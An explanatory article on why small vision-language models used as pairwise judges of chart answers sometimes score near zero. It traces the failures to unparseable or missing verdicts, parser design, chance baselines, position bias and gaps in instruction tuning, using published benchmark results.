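# Output-format failures in pairwise judging: why some small vision-language models score near zero

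## How a vision-language model is tested as a judge

Pairwise judging evaluates AI systems by having one model, the judge, choose the better of two answers to a question. If the question concerns an image, the judge is normally a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and replies in text. To test a judge, researchers use a program to extract the decision, or verdict, from each of its replies and compare it with a decision they count as correct. A judge can score zero because the program found no verdict in its output, whatever the quality of its decisions. *Judging the Judges* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models as judges of answers about charts, and two models of about three billion parameters scored 0%.

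Most vision-language models have three parts, which Vo (2026) describes in *From Pixels to Prompts*. A visual encoder turns the image into a sequence of vectors (lists of numbers), often by cutting it into small square patches. A language model handles the text, and a connecting mechanism lets it draw on the image vectors as it writes. These parts can be tiny. SmolVLM-256M, which *Cloud, Edge, or Split?* (2026) examines for use on drones, has a language model of only 135 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and its connecting mechanism compresses every 1,024 vectors from the encoder into 64. The language model writes its reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each token depends on the image, the prompt and the reply so far, but nothing in this process guarantees that the reply will take a particular form.

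A model's tendency to reply in the form a user requested comes mostly from instruction tuning. Developers first train a language model to continue text, then tune it on examples that pair a request with a suitable response. The resulting model follows commands about images instead of merely captioning them. A judging prompt is a demanding request because it sets out a task, several criteria and an output format at once.

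"Small" here means roughly one to ten billion parameters. The upper limit is a convention and is open to question. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough for a single user, and counts most models below ten billion parameters as small as of 2025. Shapourian, Hejazi and colleagues (2026), in *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report*, call a vision-language model compact at 9.2 billion parameters, of which only 1.4 billion are active at a time. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) presents a 30-billion-parameter language model meant to run entirely on consumer hardware.

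The main appeal of small judges is that they are cheap. Serving a 7-billion-parameter model costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one with 70 to 175 billion parameters, according to *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. In *SLMJury*, a study of text-only judges, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) calculate the cost of a commercial judge as N × (αB<sub>in</sub> + βB), where N is the number of answers to judge, B<sub>in</sub> and B are the lengths of the prompt and the reply, and α and β are the prices per token. The cost is proportional to N, and they consider it a bottleneck above about 10,000 judgments, which a team can easily reach when it uses the verdicts to train another model.

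The other attraction is privacy. A company may refuse to send its internal charts to an outside provider, but it can run a small judge on its own machines. This also avoids the risk that the provider changes the judge without notice. Some small judges are accurate enough to be useful. In the chart study by Laskar and colleagues, the best 7-billion-parameter judge agreed with the reference decisions on more than 75% of pairs in each dataset.

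### One item, from image to score

Judging takes two main forms, pointwise and pairwise. *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes the process as R = J(C<sub>1</sub>, …, C<sub>n</sub>), where J is the judge, the Cs are the candidate answers and R is the result. In pointwise judging, n = 1, and the judge typically grades the single answer on a scale such as 1 to 5. In pairwise judging, n = 2, and the judge compares the two answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a drawback of each form. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of systems under comparison, while pointwise grades may miss a subtle difference between two answers.

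In a made-up test item, the image is a bar chart showing that a shop sold 40 umbrellas in January, 55 in February and 30 in March. The question is which month had the highest sales. Answer A is "February, with 55 umbrellas", and answer B is "January, with 40 umbrellas".

The judge receives the chart, the question, both answers and a prompt. The prompt tells it to choose the better answer and return only a JSON object with two fields: "winner", which must be A or B, and "reasoning", a brief explanation. JSON (JavaScript Object Notation) is a text format that stores data in named fields, so a program can look up each field by name. *Lost in Translation* (Laskar, Islam and colleagues, 2026), a test of judges in 25 languages, uses a prompt of this design. In that test, dropping the explanation lowered accuracy by 2.2% for the smaller of two Qwen3-VL models and by 4% for the larger.

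Suppose that the judge writes this:

`{"winner": "A", "reasoning": "The tallest bar is February, at 55."}`

The parser, the program that extracts the verdict, loads the text as JSON, looks up "winner", checks that its value is permitted, and returns A. The scoring program then compares A with the reference label, the decision that counts as correct. The label here is also A, so the judge gets the item right.

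Now suppose that it writes this instead:

`Answer A is better. The tallest bar is February, at 55.`

A person can read the same verdict and reason in this output, but the parser returns nothing because the text is not JSON. Some benchmarks count unreadable outputs as wrong, so the judge gets no point for a correct decision.

Benchmarks differ in how much deviation their parsers accept. *LaoBench* (2025), a benchmark for the Lao language, requires the value of "winner" to be exactly "A", "B" or "Tie", so "Answer A" inside otherwise valid JSON would fail. The prompts in the 2025 chart study name the field "Model" and the values "Model A", "Model B" and "Tie", so an output that satisfies one of these formats breaks the other. Laddha and colleagues define a judge as three functions in sequence: one builds the prompt, one generates the text, and one parses it into "Correct", "Incorrect" or "Undefined".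 Under that definition, the model performs only the second function, and the benchmark scores the prompt and parser along with it.

Reference labels come from people or from stronger models. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an early benchmark of vision-language judges, six of its authors labelled the answers. The 2025 chart study took about 100,000 judgments from GPT-4o and LLaVA-Critic-70B, a 70-billion-parameter model that specialises in judging. In the chart portion of the multilingual benchmark, Laskar and colleagues took the labels from GPT-5 and had three people check 300 of them; at least two of the three agreed with GPT-5 in 93.5% of cases. The umbrella question can be settled by looking at the chart, but many real items depend on which answer is more informative, and for those a high score means agreement with whoever supplied the labels.

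Accuracy is the number of verdicts that match the reference label, divided by the number of pairs. A judge with 640 matches in 1,000 pairs has an accuracy of 64%.

### What guessing would earn

An accuracy figure means little without the chance level, which is the accuracy a judge would reach by guessing. Suppose the only possible labels are A and B, and each is correct for half of the pairs. A judge that ignores the answers and picks A with probability q will be right with probability q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½, which is ½ for every value of q, whether the judge flips a coin or always picks A.

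This result no longer holds when the judge can also declare a tie, because the chance level then depends on both the judge's verdicts and the correct labels. The formula is q<sub>A</sub>p<sub>A</sub> + q<sub>B</sub>p<sub>B</sub> + q<sub>T</sub>p<sub>T</sub>, where each q is how often the judge gives a verdict (A, B or tie) and each p is how often that verdict is the correct label. In *Deploying Tiny LVLM Judges for Real-World Evaluation of Chart Models*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2025) report the label counts for two sets of chart comparisons that they assembled for training a judge. The set with one criterion per prompt has 1,500 labels for A, 1,424 for B and 2,000 ties. The set with two criteria per prompt has 568 for A, 226 for B and 268 ties. Applying the formula to these counts gives the following chance levels.

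| Way of guessing | Two options, balanced labels | Chart set, one criterion | Chart set, two criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 50% | 30.5% | 53.5% |
| Always B | 50% | 28.9% | 21.3% |
| Always tie | not possible | 40.6% | 25.2% |
| Coin flip between A and B | 50% | 29.7% | 37.4% |
| Each of the three equally often | not possible | 33.3% | 33.3% |

A judge that always answers A would thus score between 30.5% and 53.5% with no ability to judge. Zheng and colleagues give the agreement between two random judges as 33% when ties count and 50% when they do not. These figures are correct for judges that choose every option equally often.

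The same judge also tends to score lower when ties are included. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, GPT-4V matched the human label in 77.3% of cases without ties and in 63.6% with them. LLaVA-1.5-13b, a 13-billion-parameter open model, fell from 50.4% to 38.4%. Comparing that 38.4% with a chance level of 50% would wrongly suggest that the model judges worse than a coin flip.

### Judging each pair in both orders

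Many judges favour an answer because of its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues measured this position bias by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced two very similar answers, and showing the pair to each judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave consistent results in 65.0% of cases. Claude-v1 was consistent in 23.8% and favoured the first answer in 75.0%. The test is hard because the answers are nearly identical, and these models date from 2023, but the problem persists in recent small models. In the multilingual benchmark, InternVL-3.5-2B's accuracy differed between the two orders by 55.9 percentage points on general image questions and by 5.9 points on charts.

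The usual remedy is to judge every pair twice, with the order of the answers swapped. In the umbrella item, the second prompt would show the January answer as A and the February answer as B, and a consistent judge would have to change its letter from A to B. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in chatbot answers, states formally that the verdict must favor the same answer in its new position and that a tie must remain a tie. When ties are possible, 50% is again the wrong baseline for this consistency. *mimeo* (2026), a study in which several models compare answers, points out that the chance rate depends on how often the judge uses wins, losses and ties.

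Laskar and colleagues combine the two verdicts by averaging accuracy over both orders. The correct label is then A once and B once for each pair, so a judge that always picks the first answer scores exactly 50%. Zheng and colleagues use a more cautious rule, under which an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and any disagreement counts as a tie. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of text judges that shares its main title with the chart study, applied this rule to pairs with a clearly better answer. Agreement with the labels fell by 3 to 13 percentage points because the rule turned correct verdicts into ties. With either method, the parser has to read two outputs per pair.

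### Two abilities in one score

Pairwise judging is meant to measure whether a model can choose the better answer, but the score also depends on whether the model can return its verdict in the right format. Formatting ability is therefore a confound, a factor other than the one being measured that also affects the score, so the score alone cannot show which ability has changed. The umbrella item requires both abilities, and its score records only whether the model succeeded at both.

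Suppose two judges each compare 1,000 pairs with balanced labels and no ties, and unreadable outputs count as wrong. The parser can read 500 of the first judge's verdicts, of which 400 are correct, and all 1,000 of the second judge's, of which 400 are also correct. Both judges score 40%, but the first was right in 80% of its readable verdicts, while the second did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing.

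Format problems can also affect benchmarks that don't test judges. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 21.1% required structured output, such as JSON, for at least some items. They warn that such requirements can be difficult for models in their own right and can confound the results. With strong judges the effect may be negligible. Zheng and colleagues (2023) reported wrong output formats separately, and the rates, from zero for GPT-4 to 3.8% for the weaker models, would hardly change an assessment of a judge.

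Output-format failures can push a judge's accuracy below chance when they affect half or all of its outputs. A judge that guesses on 1,000 balanced pairs will score near 50% and has almost no chance of scoring zero. To score zero with readable verdicts, it would have to pick the worse answer every time, which takes as much discrimination as always picking the better one. An accuracy far below chance is therefore a reason to read the raw outputs before drawing any conclusion about the model's judgment.

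## Models that scored zero, and what they wrote

The two judges that scored 0% in *Judging the Judges*, the 2025 chart study, are PaliGemma-3B and ChartGemma-3B. PaliGemma is a general vision-language model from Google, and ChartGemma is a version of it further trained on chart tasks. The paper shows one failed output from each, and a follow-up by the same team shows four more from other judges. These six outputs are a small sample, but they are too varied to describe simply as "wrong format."

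### Accuracy beside format adherence

The researchers tested 13 judges, all open models with two to nine billion parameters, on three sets of chart material. OpenCQA has about 1,100 test questions that call for an explanatory answer. The other two sets come from VisText and have about 1,200 captions each. L1 captions describe a chart's construction, such as its type and axis labels, and L2/L3 captions describe statistics and trends. Two older commercial models, Gemini-1.0-Pro and Claude-3-Haiku, wrote the competing answers. The researchers scored each judge separately against labels from GPT-4o and from LLaVA-Critic-70B.

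The pairwise prompts allow ties, request an "Explanation" field after the verdict and forbid any text outside the JSON. If the parser could not extract a verdict, the researchers counted the pair as wrong. Format adherence is the share of a judge's outputs that followed the required JSON format, and the researchers reported it as a single average over all datasets. The accuracies below are averages over the two sets of labels.

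| Judge | OpenCQA | VisText L1 | VisText L2/L3 | Format adherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ChartGemma-3B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.0% | 27.2% | 3.0% | 78.9% |
| Idefics-9B | 20.3% | 20.9% | 24.3% | 35.0% |
| XGen-MM-3.8B | 71.6% | 75.4% | 70.7% | 97.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 79.5% | 79.1% | 77.1% | 99.7% |

Both accuracy scores of zero coincide with zero format adherence, and the most accurate judge, LLaVA-Critic-7B, also has the best adherence. Size does not explain the pattern. Idefics-9B is the largest model in the study and one of the worst, while XGen-MM, with 3.8 billion parameters, exceeds 70% on all three sets.

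A model that scored zero on format adherence may still have given some readable verdicts, because a parser can accept an output that breaks some of the rules. The study's pointwise task, in which judges rate on a scale from 1 to 5, gives better evidence. It measures the average distance between the judge's grade and the reference grade. Two grades can differ by at most 4, and the researchers assigned a distance of 5 to any output they could not read. PaliGemma and ChartGemma have an average distance of 5.0 on every dataset, so almost none of their ratings can have been readable. Idefics-9B has an average distance of 4.8 on VisText L1, so at least three quarters of its ratings there were unreadable.

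The researchers report that they read outputs by hand and found ignored instructions and improper JSON. This explanation for the zeros is better supported than their earlier one, poor alignment with the reference judgments, because a judge's verdicts can only disagree with the labels if it has returned some verdicts.

### A repeated title and two print statements

PaliGemma's printed output comes from the rating task, in which the model had to grade how informative a chart caption was. The chart shows car registrations in Europe in 2019 by market segment. The model wrote a line that reads like the chart's title, repeated it many times, and broke off partway through the word "Europe". The output contains no grade, no comment on the caption and no JSON.

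ChartGemma was given a pairwise task in which both candidate answers were short Python programs that calculated a ratio from the chart. The instruction required code without comments, and only the second program complied. ChartGemma replied with two print statements, one for "Model A" and one for "Model B", and did not choose between them.

A better parser could not have found a decision in either output, because neither contains one. In the umbrella example, by contrast, a person could see at once that the judge had chosen answer A. However, the paper prints one output per model and no pairwise output from PaliGemma, so some of the other rejected replies may have contained a choice.

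### A looser parser, and the same zeros

The ChartGemma example comes from Chart-Instruct-Eval, which tests whether judges notice when an answer ignores its instructions. The researchers took 400 charts and wrote a detailed instruction for each, with requirements on format, length and structure. They then prepared two answers by hand that had similar content, but only one followed the instruction. The printed prompt does not include a tie as an option.

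Many judges that had written proper JSON in the earlier tests used the wrong format here, and the original parser rejected most of the verdicts. The researchers rewrote the parser to accept more variation because this test was about judgment, not format. With the new parser, mPLUG-Owl3-7B reached 93.5% and Qwen2-VL-7B 87.0%, while PaliGemma and ChartGemma stayed at 0.0%.

If strict parsing had been the only obstacle for these two models, a looser parser should have raised their scores at least a little. The strength of this evidence depends on how loose the new parser was, and the paper does not list its rules. The new parser probably did not accept every mention of an option as an answer. If it had returned the first label it found, it would have counted ChartGemma's print statements as votes for A, and such votes would normally earn some points over 400 pairs.

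Other judges' scores are hard to interpret even after the change. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 13.5%, Idefics-9B 20.5% and LLaVA-Next-7B 27.0%, all far below the 50% expected by chance with balanced labels. Many of their outputs may still have been unreadable. A strong preference for the first answer could also produce such scores if the better answer usually came second. The study doesn't report the order of the answers or the share of readable outputs for this test.

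### Asking for two verdicts at once

A judge that normally does very well can score zero when the requested format changes. In their October 2025 follow-up, Laskar and colleagues tested seven of the same models on OpenCQA in two ways. In the single-criterion condition, the judge compared two answers on informativeness and factual correctness in separate prompts. In the multi-criteria condition, one prompt requested both verdicts as a JSON array, a list in square brackets with one object per verdict. Each object needed a third field, "Type", to name the criterion. The combined prompt was meant to save money by replacing two calls to the model with one.

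| Judge | Accuracy, one verdict | Accuracy, two verdicts | Format adherence, one verdict | Format adherence, two verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 76.78% | 0.00% | 99.57% | 0.00% |
| LLaVA-Next-7B | 72.13% | 0.93% | 98.57% | 2.29% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 64.59% | 17.63% | 94.01% | 34.88% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 49.54% | 22.16% | 81.10% | 44.29% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 66.74% | 40.62% | 97.78% | 74.98% |
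| XGen-MM-3.8B | 66.88% | 44.07% | 96.33% | 85.54% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision-3.8B | 47.00% | 46.74% | 79.99% | 92.28% |

LLaVA-Critic-7B went from the best accuracy to the worst on the same charts. It had earlier agreed with the labels on three quarters of the pairs, so it was evidently able to compare such answers. It may have judged somewhat worse with two criteria to consider, but we can't tell from an accuracy of zero when adherence was also zero. The researchers report similar errors from a larger model, LLaVA-Critic-70B, which was one of the two reference judges.

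Format accounts for only part of the losses in the other rows. XGen-MM's format adherence fell by about 11 points. Its accuracy fell from 57.13% to 19.80% on factual correctness, but only from 76.63% to 68.33% on informativeness. An unreadable reply would lose a point on both criteria, so something else must have gone wrong with the verdicts on factual correctness. Phi-3.5-Vision followed the array format more often than the simpler one, and its accuracy hardly changed.

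Besides the number of verdicts, the two conditions may also have differed in their formatting instructions. The earlier study's single-verdict prompts tell the judge to write nothing but the JSON. The multi-criteria prompt printed in the follow-up doesn't, so a judge that added a remark after the array broke a rule that the prompt never stated but the parser enforced.

The follow-up prints one rejected reply from each of four judges:

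- LLaVA-Next-7B chose answer A on both criteria, with the correct field names and values. It wrote two separate JSON objects, one after the other, and left out the square brackets and comma that would have made them an array.
- InternLM-XComposer-7B wrote an array with A in the first object and B in the second. It put the name of the criterion at the end of each explanation and not in a field of its own.
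- LLaVA-Critic-7B wrote a complete array, with A for informativeness and B for factual correctness, and then added a paragraph of prose. The paragraph names A as the better answer on both criteria.
- Qwen2-VL-2B wrote one object with an entry for each answer. It described the first answer as informative and factual and criticised the second for offering no insight into the causes. It never named a winner, and it labelled both entries as being about informativeness.

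A person could score the LLaVA-Next reply in seconds. The InternLM reply is nearly as easy to read, although its explanations describe both answers as accurate, which would fit a tie on factual correctness better than a win for B. The LLaVA-Critic reply has a clear verdict on informativeness but two opposite verdicts on factual correctness. The Qwen2-VL-2B reply contains no verdict.

### Five kinds of failure

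A useful classification of these outputs starts with what their text contains, because the parser rejected all of them and a single reply seldom shows the cause of the failure.

| Class | What a reader finds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Parser miss | A clear choice for every verdict requested | LLaVA-Next-7B's two separate objects |
| Incomplete verdict | A clear choice for some of the verdicts requested | A reply that covers informativeness twice and factual correctness never |
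| Missing verdict | Relevant text with no choice | Qwen2-VL-2B's two assessments |
| Degenerate text | No choice, and text that repeats itself or has lost contact with the task | PaliGemma's repeated line |
| Truncated output | No choice, because the text stops before reaching one | An explanation that uses up the length limit |

Degenerate text and truncated output are missing verdicts in the broad sense, since they contain no decision, but they should be counted separately because they need different fixes. A higher length limit may help a judge whose output was cut off, but PaliGemma would only repeat the same line more times. ChartGemma's print statements fit best under missing verdicts because the reply is short, complete and made of the permitted labels.

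An incomplete verdict can arise only when the prompt asks for more than one. Laskar and colleagues saw both Qwen2-VL-2B and Qwen2-VL-7B give two entries for informativeness and none for factual correctness. This error may explain why the 7B model's accuracy on factual correctness fell from 60.11% to 10.36% between the two conditions, while its accuracy on informativeness barely changed (73.37% and 70.88%). For prompts of this kind, it makes sense to count verdicts rather than whole replies. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a multilingual benchmark of text-only judges, does this. Its joint prompt asks for five verdicts, and a reply with four readable ones counts as four successes and one failure.

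Mikhailov and colleagues also compared how often judges followed the requested format with how often a parser could still read their verdicts. Across 12 judges, 76.9% of replies to the joint prompt followed the format exactly, but the parser recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. The gap was widest for Phi-4-mini, a small model, when each prompt covered one criterion. Only 8.1% of its replies followed the format, but the parser recovered 69.3% of its verdicts. A parser that accepted only the exact format would have made Phi-4-mini look almost incapable of judging.

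Vision-language judges show a similar gap. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) had models decide which of two statements about a video was true and finish with a line that began "Answer:". In one test of 800 requests, GLM-4.5V left out the line or wrote it wrongly 727 times. A more tolerant rule, which searched for the last choice in the text, failed on only 184 replies, and the length limit cut off another 10. At least 533 of the 727 format errors therefore contained a choice that the rule could extract. Counting only the requested line gave 28 correct answers (3.5% of all requests), while the tolerant rule gave 232 (29%). Even with most of the format problem removed, 29% is a poor result for a choice between two statements, and format cannot explain it.

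### Borderline cases

The hardest outputs to classify are explanations that favour one answer without choosing it. A judge of the umbrella item might write, "Answer A reads the tallest bar correctly, while answer B names the wrong month." Almost anyone would infer a verdict for A. Mikhailov and colleagues require the parser to find an explicit verdict and don't let it infer one from free text, so under their rule this reply would count as a missing verdict. Laddha and colleagues used a more permissive parser, which tries six patterns in turn, among them sentences such as "the solution is ...", and as a last resort takes whichever of the words "correct" and "incorrect" appears last in the reply.

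The strict rule makes sense because someone who looks at the chart knows that A is right, and may therefore read a vague explanation as a vote for A. The judge would then get credit for the reader's judgment. The opposing argument is that the strict rule throws away evidence, and that a reader who never sees the question or the answers cannot make this mistake. Mikhailov and colleagues tested such readers on 390 explanations that judges had written for their verdicts. When the judge's verdict disagreed with the human label, the readers identified the judge's verdict from 87% of the explanations and the human one from only 2%, so they were plainly reading the judge's opinion and not supplying their own.

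That result supports having people read the outputs carefully, but it does not justify treating every one-sided explanation as a verdict. The explanations came from judges that had already chosen a response, and many contain sentences such as "Response B is better because ...". An output without a verdict is likely to be vaguer. Pairs of readers in the same test agreed on 92% of the explanations they both read. Of their 11 disagreements, 8 involved the option "Can't tell", so readers usually disagreed about whether an explanation favoured either answer, rather than which one it favoured. It is more defensible to classify an output as a parser miss only if it states a decision, and to count one-sided explanations separately among the missing verdicts.

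Using a language model to extract verdicts is riskier. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (2026), a study of models that look for security flaws in code, used three other models to read about 5,200 outputs that had no verdict line. They assigned a verdict to all but 0.2 to 0.3% of the outputs. Some of those outputs surely contained a decision in another form, but a model that almost never reports a missing verdict can't distinguish outputs with no verdict from those whose verdict the parser missed. The resulting score in that study also depended on which model read the outputs.

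Contradictory replies are a different problem because they contain too many decisions. In the LLaVA-Critic-7B reply, the "Model" field gives factual correctness to B, but the closing paragraph gives it to A. A parser that reads the field would return B, and one that takes the last statement would return A. Mikhailov and colleagues treat conflicting decisions as invalid, which seems the safest rule, since under either of the other two the verdict would depend on the parser's design. The reply would then count as an incomplete verdict, with a clear choice on informativeness only. They do not, however, let an explanation override an earlier verdict, so InternLM's choice of B on factual correctness stands, however weak the reasons for it.

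A reply cut short by the length limit may still be a parser miss. If the judge writes "Model" before "Explanation", as in the chart prompts, the verdict is complete within the first few words. Losing the end of the explanation makes the JSON invalid but leaves the choice clear. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026) scores a truncated response by whether its answer can be recovered. It logs empty responses and refusals separately, and both would be missing verdicts here. In the multi-criteria experiment, replies could have at most 300 tokens. The printed InternLM reply runs to nearly 200 words, but its second "Model" field comes just past the halfway point, so a slightly longer reply would have lost the end of its last explanation and kept both choices.

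Repetition often ends in truncation, so the two classes overlap. PaliGemma's output breaks off in the middle of a word, presumably at a length limit, but it had begun repeating itself long before that. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) attributes many of one text judge's failed replies to the same kind of loop, in which a model repeats a phrase until something stops it. These outputs count as degenerate text because the repetition began before the cutoff and would have continued under any limit.

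If the prompt allows ties, "both answers are equally good" is a clear verdict, and rejecting it is a parser miss. But Chart-Instruct-Eval requires the judge to pick A or B, so there the same sentence is a missing verdict.

### The unexplained 3% of Qwen2-VL-2B

Even a very low score can be impossible to classify without the raw outputs. Qwen2-VL-2B scored 54.0% on OpenCQA and 3.0% on the L2/L3 captions of VisText, and its format adherence was 78.9%. At first sight, that adherence seems too high for a format failure, since it suggests that the judge returned mostly readable verdicts and got nearly all of them wrong.

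However, the 78.9% is an average over several tasks. If it gives equal weight to six tasks, one pairwise and one rating task for each of the three datasets, then every pairwise output on the L2/L3 captions could have been unreadable, provided that adherence on the other five tasks averaged about 94.7%.

Some evidence favours this explanation. After reading the outputs, the researchers reported improper JSON from the low-scoring models as a group, which includes Qwen2-VL-2B. That model's ratings show that any such failure was specific to the pairwise task. On the same captions, its ratings differed from LLaVA-Critic-70B's by only 0.6 on average. Each unreadable rating counts as a distance of 5, so at most about 13% of them can have been unreadable.

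A figure from the follow-up study is evidence against total failure. With one verdict per prompt, Qwen2-VL-2B's format adherence on OpenCQA was 81.10%, averaged over the pairwise and rating tasks. If that also holds for the earlier study, two of its six cells average 81.1%. Complete failure in a third cell, pairwise judging of the L2/L3 captions, would then limit overall adherence to 77.0%, even if the other three cells were perfect. The reported figure is 78.9%, which would require at least 11% of the pairwise outputs on those captions to follow the format. The margin is small, however, and the 81.10% covers only two of the earlier study's four criteria. Near-total failure remains possible even if the figure holds.

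The judge could also get this score with readable outputs if it nearly always answered "Tie". Its accuracy would then be about the share of ties among the reference labels. The judge scored 2.5% against GPT-4o's labels and 3.4% against LLaVA-Critic-70B's, so ties would have to make up about those shares of each set. Such low shares are plausible because models supplied the labels, and Mikhailov and colleagues found that model judges declare ties far less often than people do.

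Qwen2-VL-2B's position bias makes it less likely that the model always declared a tie on the L2/L3 captions. *Judging the Judges* tested whether the model's decision changed when the answers swapped places, and reports a position bias of 71.9%, averaged over all datasets. A judge that always declares a tie never changes its decision, so if the L2/L3 captions contributed zero and the three datasets had equal weight, the average could not exceed 66.7%. This argument holds only if the researchers counted a repeated "Tie" as consistent. If their program treated any repeated label as a sign of bias, which would be correct for A and B, constant ties would raise the figure.

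Another possibility is that the model often named no winner. The follow-up prints a reply from the same model that appears to be valid JSON, with entries for both answers but no winner. Such replies could count as following the JSON format yet give the parser no verdict, so adherence could be high and accuracy near zero even without any ties. That reply came from the multi-criteria prompt, and it is unknown whether the model did the same with the simpler one.

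The published averages are not enough to show which of these explanations is true, and more than one may be. It would be enough to know how many of the pairwise outputs on the L2/L3 captions the parser read as A, as B and as a tie, and how many it could not read.

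## Why small vision-language models fail to return a verdict

These failures have at least five plausible causes, most of which concern a model's training rather than its size. Experiments support some of these causes, while others rest on a reasonable mechanism and a suggestive score.

### PaliGemma had never learned to follow instructions

In *PaliGemma*, Beyer, Steiner and colleagues (2024) present their model as a base that users should tune on their own task before relying on it. They built it on the raw version of the language model Gemma, not the instruction-tuned one, and added no instruction tuning of their own. They warn that the resulting models are not "user (or benchmark) friendly".

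In PaliGemma's training, every prompt began with a short prefix that named the task. The prefix "ocr" was used for transcribing all the text in the image, "caption" and a language code for writing a caption, and "detect" and an object's name for locating that object. Questions followed the words "answer en". PaliGemma learned to respond to a handful of fixed commands and had no practice at working out a new task from a description.

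Its training prompts were also much shorter than a judging prompt. In the main stage of training, which covered a billion examples, the prompt and answer together could have at most 128 tokens. A later stage raised the limit to 512, largely to make room for longer answers, such as a transcription of all the text on a page. The pairwise prompt that *Judging the Judges* prints for OpenCQA has about 150 words of instructions, which exceeds the first limit. One question from that dataset and its two candidate answers bring the total to about 280 words, or probably 350 tokens or more, which would use up most of the second limit before the judge began its answer.

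Length is unlikely to be the whole problem, because the underlying Gemma model can handle about 8,000 tokens of text. Line breaks may also matter. Beyer and colleagues used a line break to mark where the prompt ends and the answer begins, and none of their training prompts contained one. A judging prompt with several paragraphs contains many, so PaliGemma may have received the signal to start answering long before the prompt ended. This is a guess, since no one running the chart tests checked it, and it would not apply if their program removed the line breaks.

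PaliGemma's repeated title fits this history. A caption or transcription can reasonably start with a title, so the model seems to have reverted to a task it was trained on.

The best evidence that training was the problem comes from the October 2025 follow-up, in which Laskar and colleagues tuned PaliGemma on chart judgments written by Gemini-1.5-Pro. Its pairwise accuracy on VisText rose from 0% to 55.9%. The same method also improved format adherence in Qwen2-VL-2B, which had already been instruction-tuned.

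| Model | Requested reply | Format adherence before tuning | Format adherence after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma-3B | One JSON object | 0% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | One JSON object | 78.9% | 95.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | Array of two objects | 44.3% | 86.6% |

The number of parameters stayed the same in each row, so PaliGemma's size and design did not prevent it from returning a verdict. The speed of the change is not surprising, because Beyer and colleagues found that, on most of their tasks, 256 examples were enough to bring PaliGemma within 20% of the score it reached with the full training data. Laskar and colleagues had 9,725 judgments for prompts with a single criterion.

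The experiment shows that PaliGemma lacked relevant training, but not that it specifically lacked general instruction tuning, because the new training examples taught the judging task and the JSON format together. To isolate the effect of general instruction tuning, someone would have to tune PaliGemma on varied instructions that included no judging, and then test it as a judge.

### Tuning on a narrow set of tasks

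ChartGemma gives reason to doubt that just any instruction tuning would have been enough. In *ChartGemma*, Masry, Thakkar and colleagues (2024) tuned PaliGemma on instructions that Gemini Flash 1.5 had generated from 122,857 chart images. The main tasks were step-by-step reasoning, summarising, fact-checking, turning a chart into a table, and writing a program to calculate an answer. The instructions also included open-ended requests, such as explaining a trend or describing the colours and lines. None of the tasks listed in the paper involves choosing between two answers.

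*Judging the Judges* tentatively attributes ChartGemma's failure to this gap. The explanation is plausible, especially since PaliGemma improved so much when given judging examples, but the study did not give ChartGemma any.

ChartGemma could make a two-way decision when the task was familiar. Masry and colleagues tested whether it could tell if a chart supported or refuted a statement, and its accuracy was between 70.3% and 74.3% on three sets of such questions. Its zero as a judge therefore doesn't mean that it was unable to choose between two options. The two print statements it wrote instead of a verdict resemble the short programs it often used to answer questions in training. But the judging prompt also quoted an instruction to write Python code, meant for the models being evaluated, and ChartGemma may just have followed that instruction.

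Models trained specifically as judges can be just as limited in the formats they can handle. The chart researchers left out one such model, Prometheus-VL-7B, because their prompts were incompatible with the input format it required. *WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for generated robot videos, avoided the problem by using each of seven specialised video judges with its original prompt and output processing. This is a fair way to compare how well the judges assess videos, but it doesn't test whether any of them could handle a different format.

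Laskar and colleagues showed that narrow tuning can remove an ability. They tuned one copy of Qwen2-VL-2B only on pairwise judgments and another only on ratings. The original model could do both tasks, but each copy lost the ability to do the one it was not tuned on. Averaging the two copies' parameters restored much of what they had lost. The researchers report these results as overall performance, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from unreadable replies.

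A second test is weaker evidence about format. ChartJudge-2B, the version of Qwen2-VL-2B tuned on chart judgments, judged about 3,000 pairs of molecule descriptions with 49.5% accuracy, compared with 80.3% for the untuned model. But the prompt required the same JSON fields as in ChartJudge-2B's training, so the tuned model may well have returned readable verdicts that were wrong.

Laskar and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-Critic-7B failed to return two verdicts in an array because its training data contained no judgments on several criteria at once. But LLaVA-Next-7B, a general model, failed almost as completely, so training as a judge can't be the only reason. The two models may have had similar gaps in their earlier training.

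### What visual training may erase

Many vision-language models start from a language model that already follows formatting instructions. Training on examples with images then adjusts some or all of that model's parameters. If few of those examples specify an output format, the model may get worse at following formatting instructions. Losing an earlier ability during later training is called catastrophic forgetting.

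Loss of instruction tuning can't explain the two zero scores, because PaliGemma's language model was never instruction-tuned and ChartGemma inherited that model. It is more relevant to judges such as Qwen2-VL-2B, which can follow a format but often don't.

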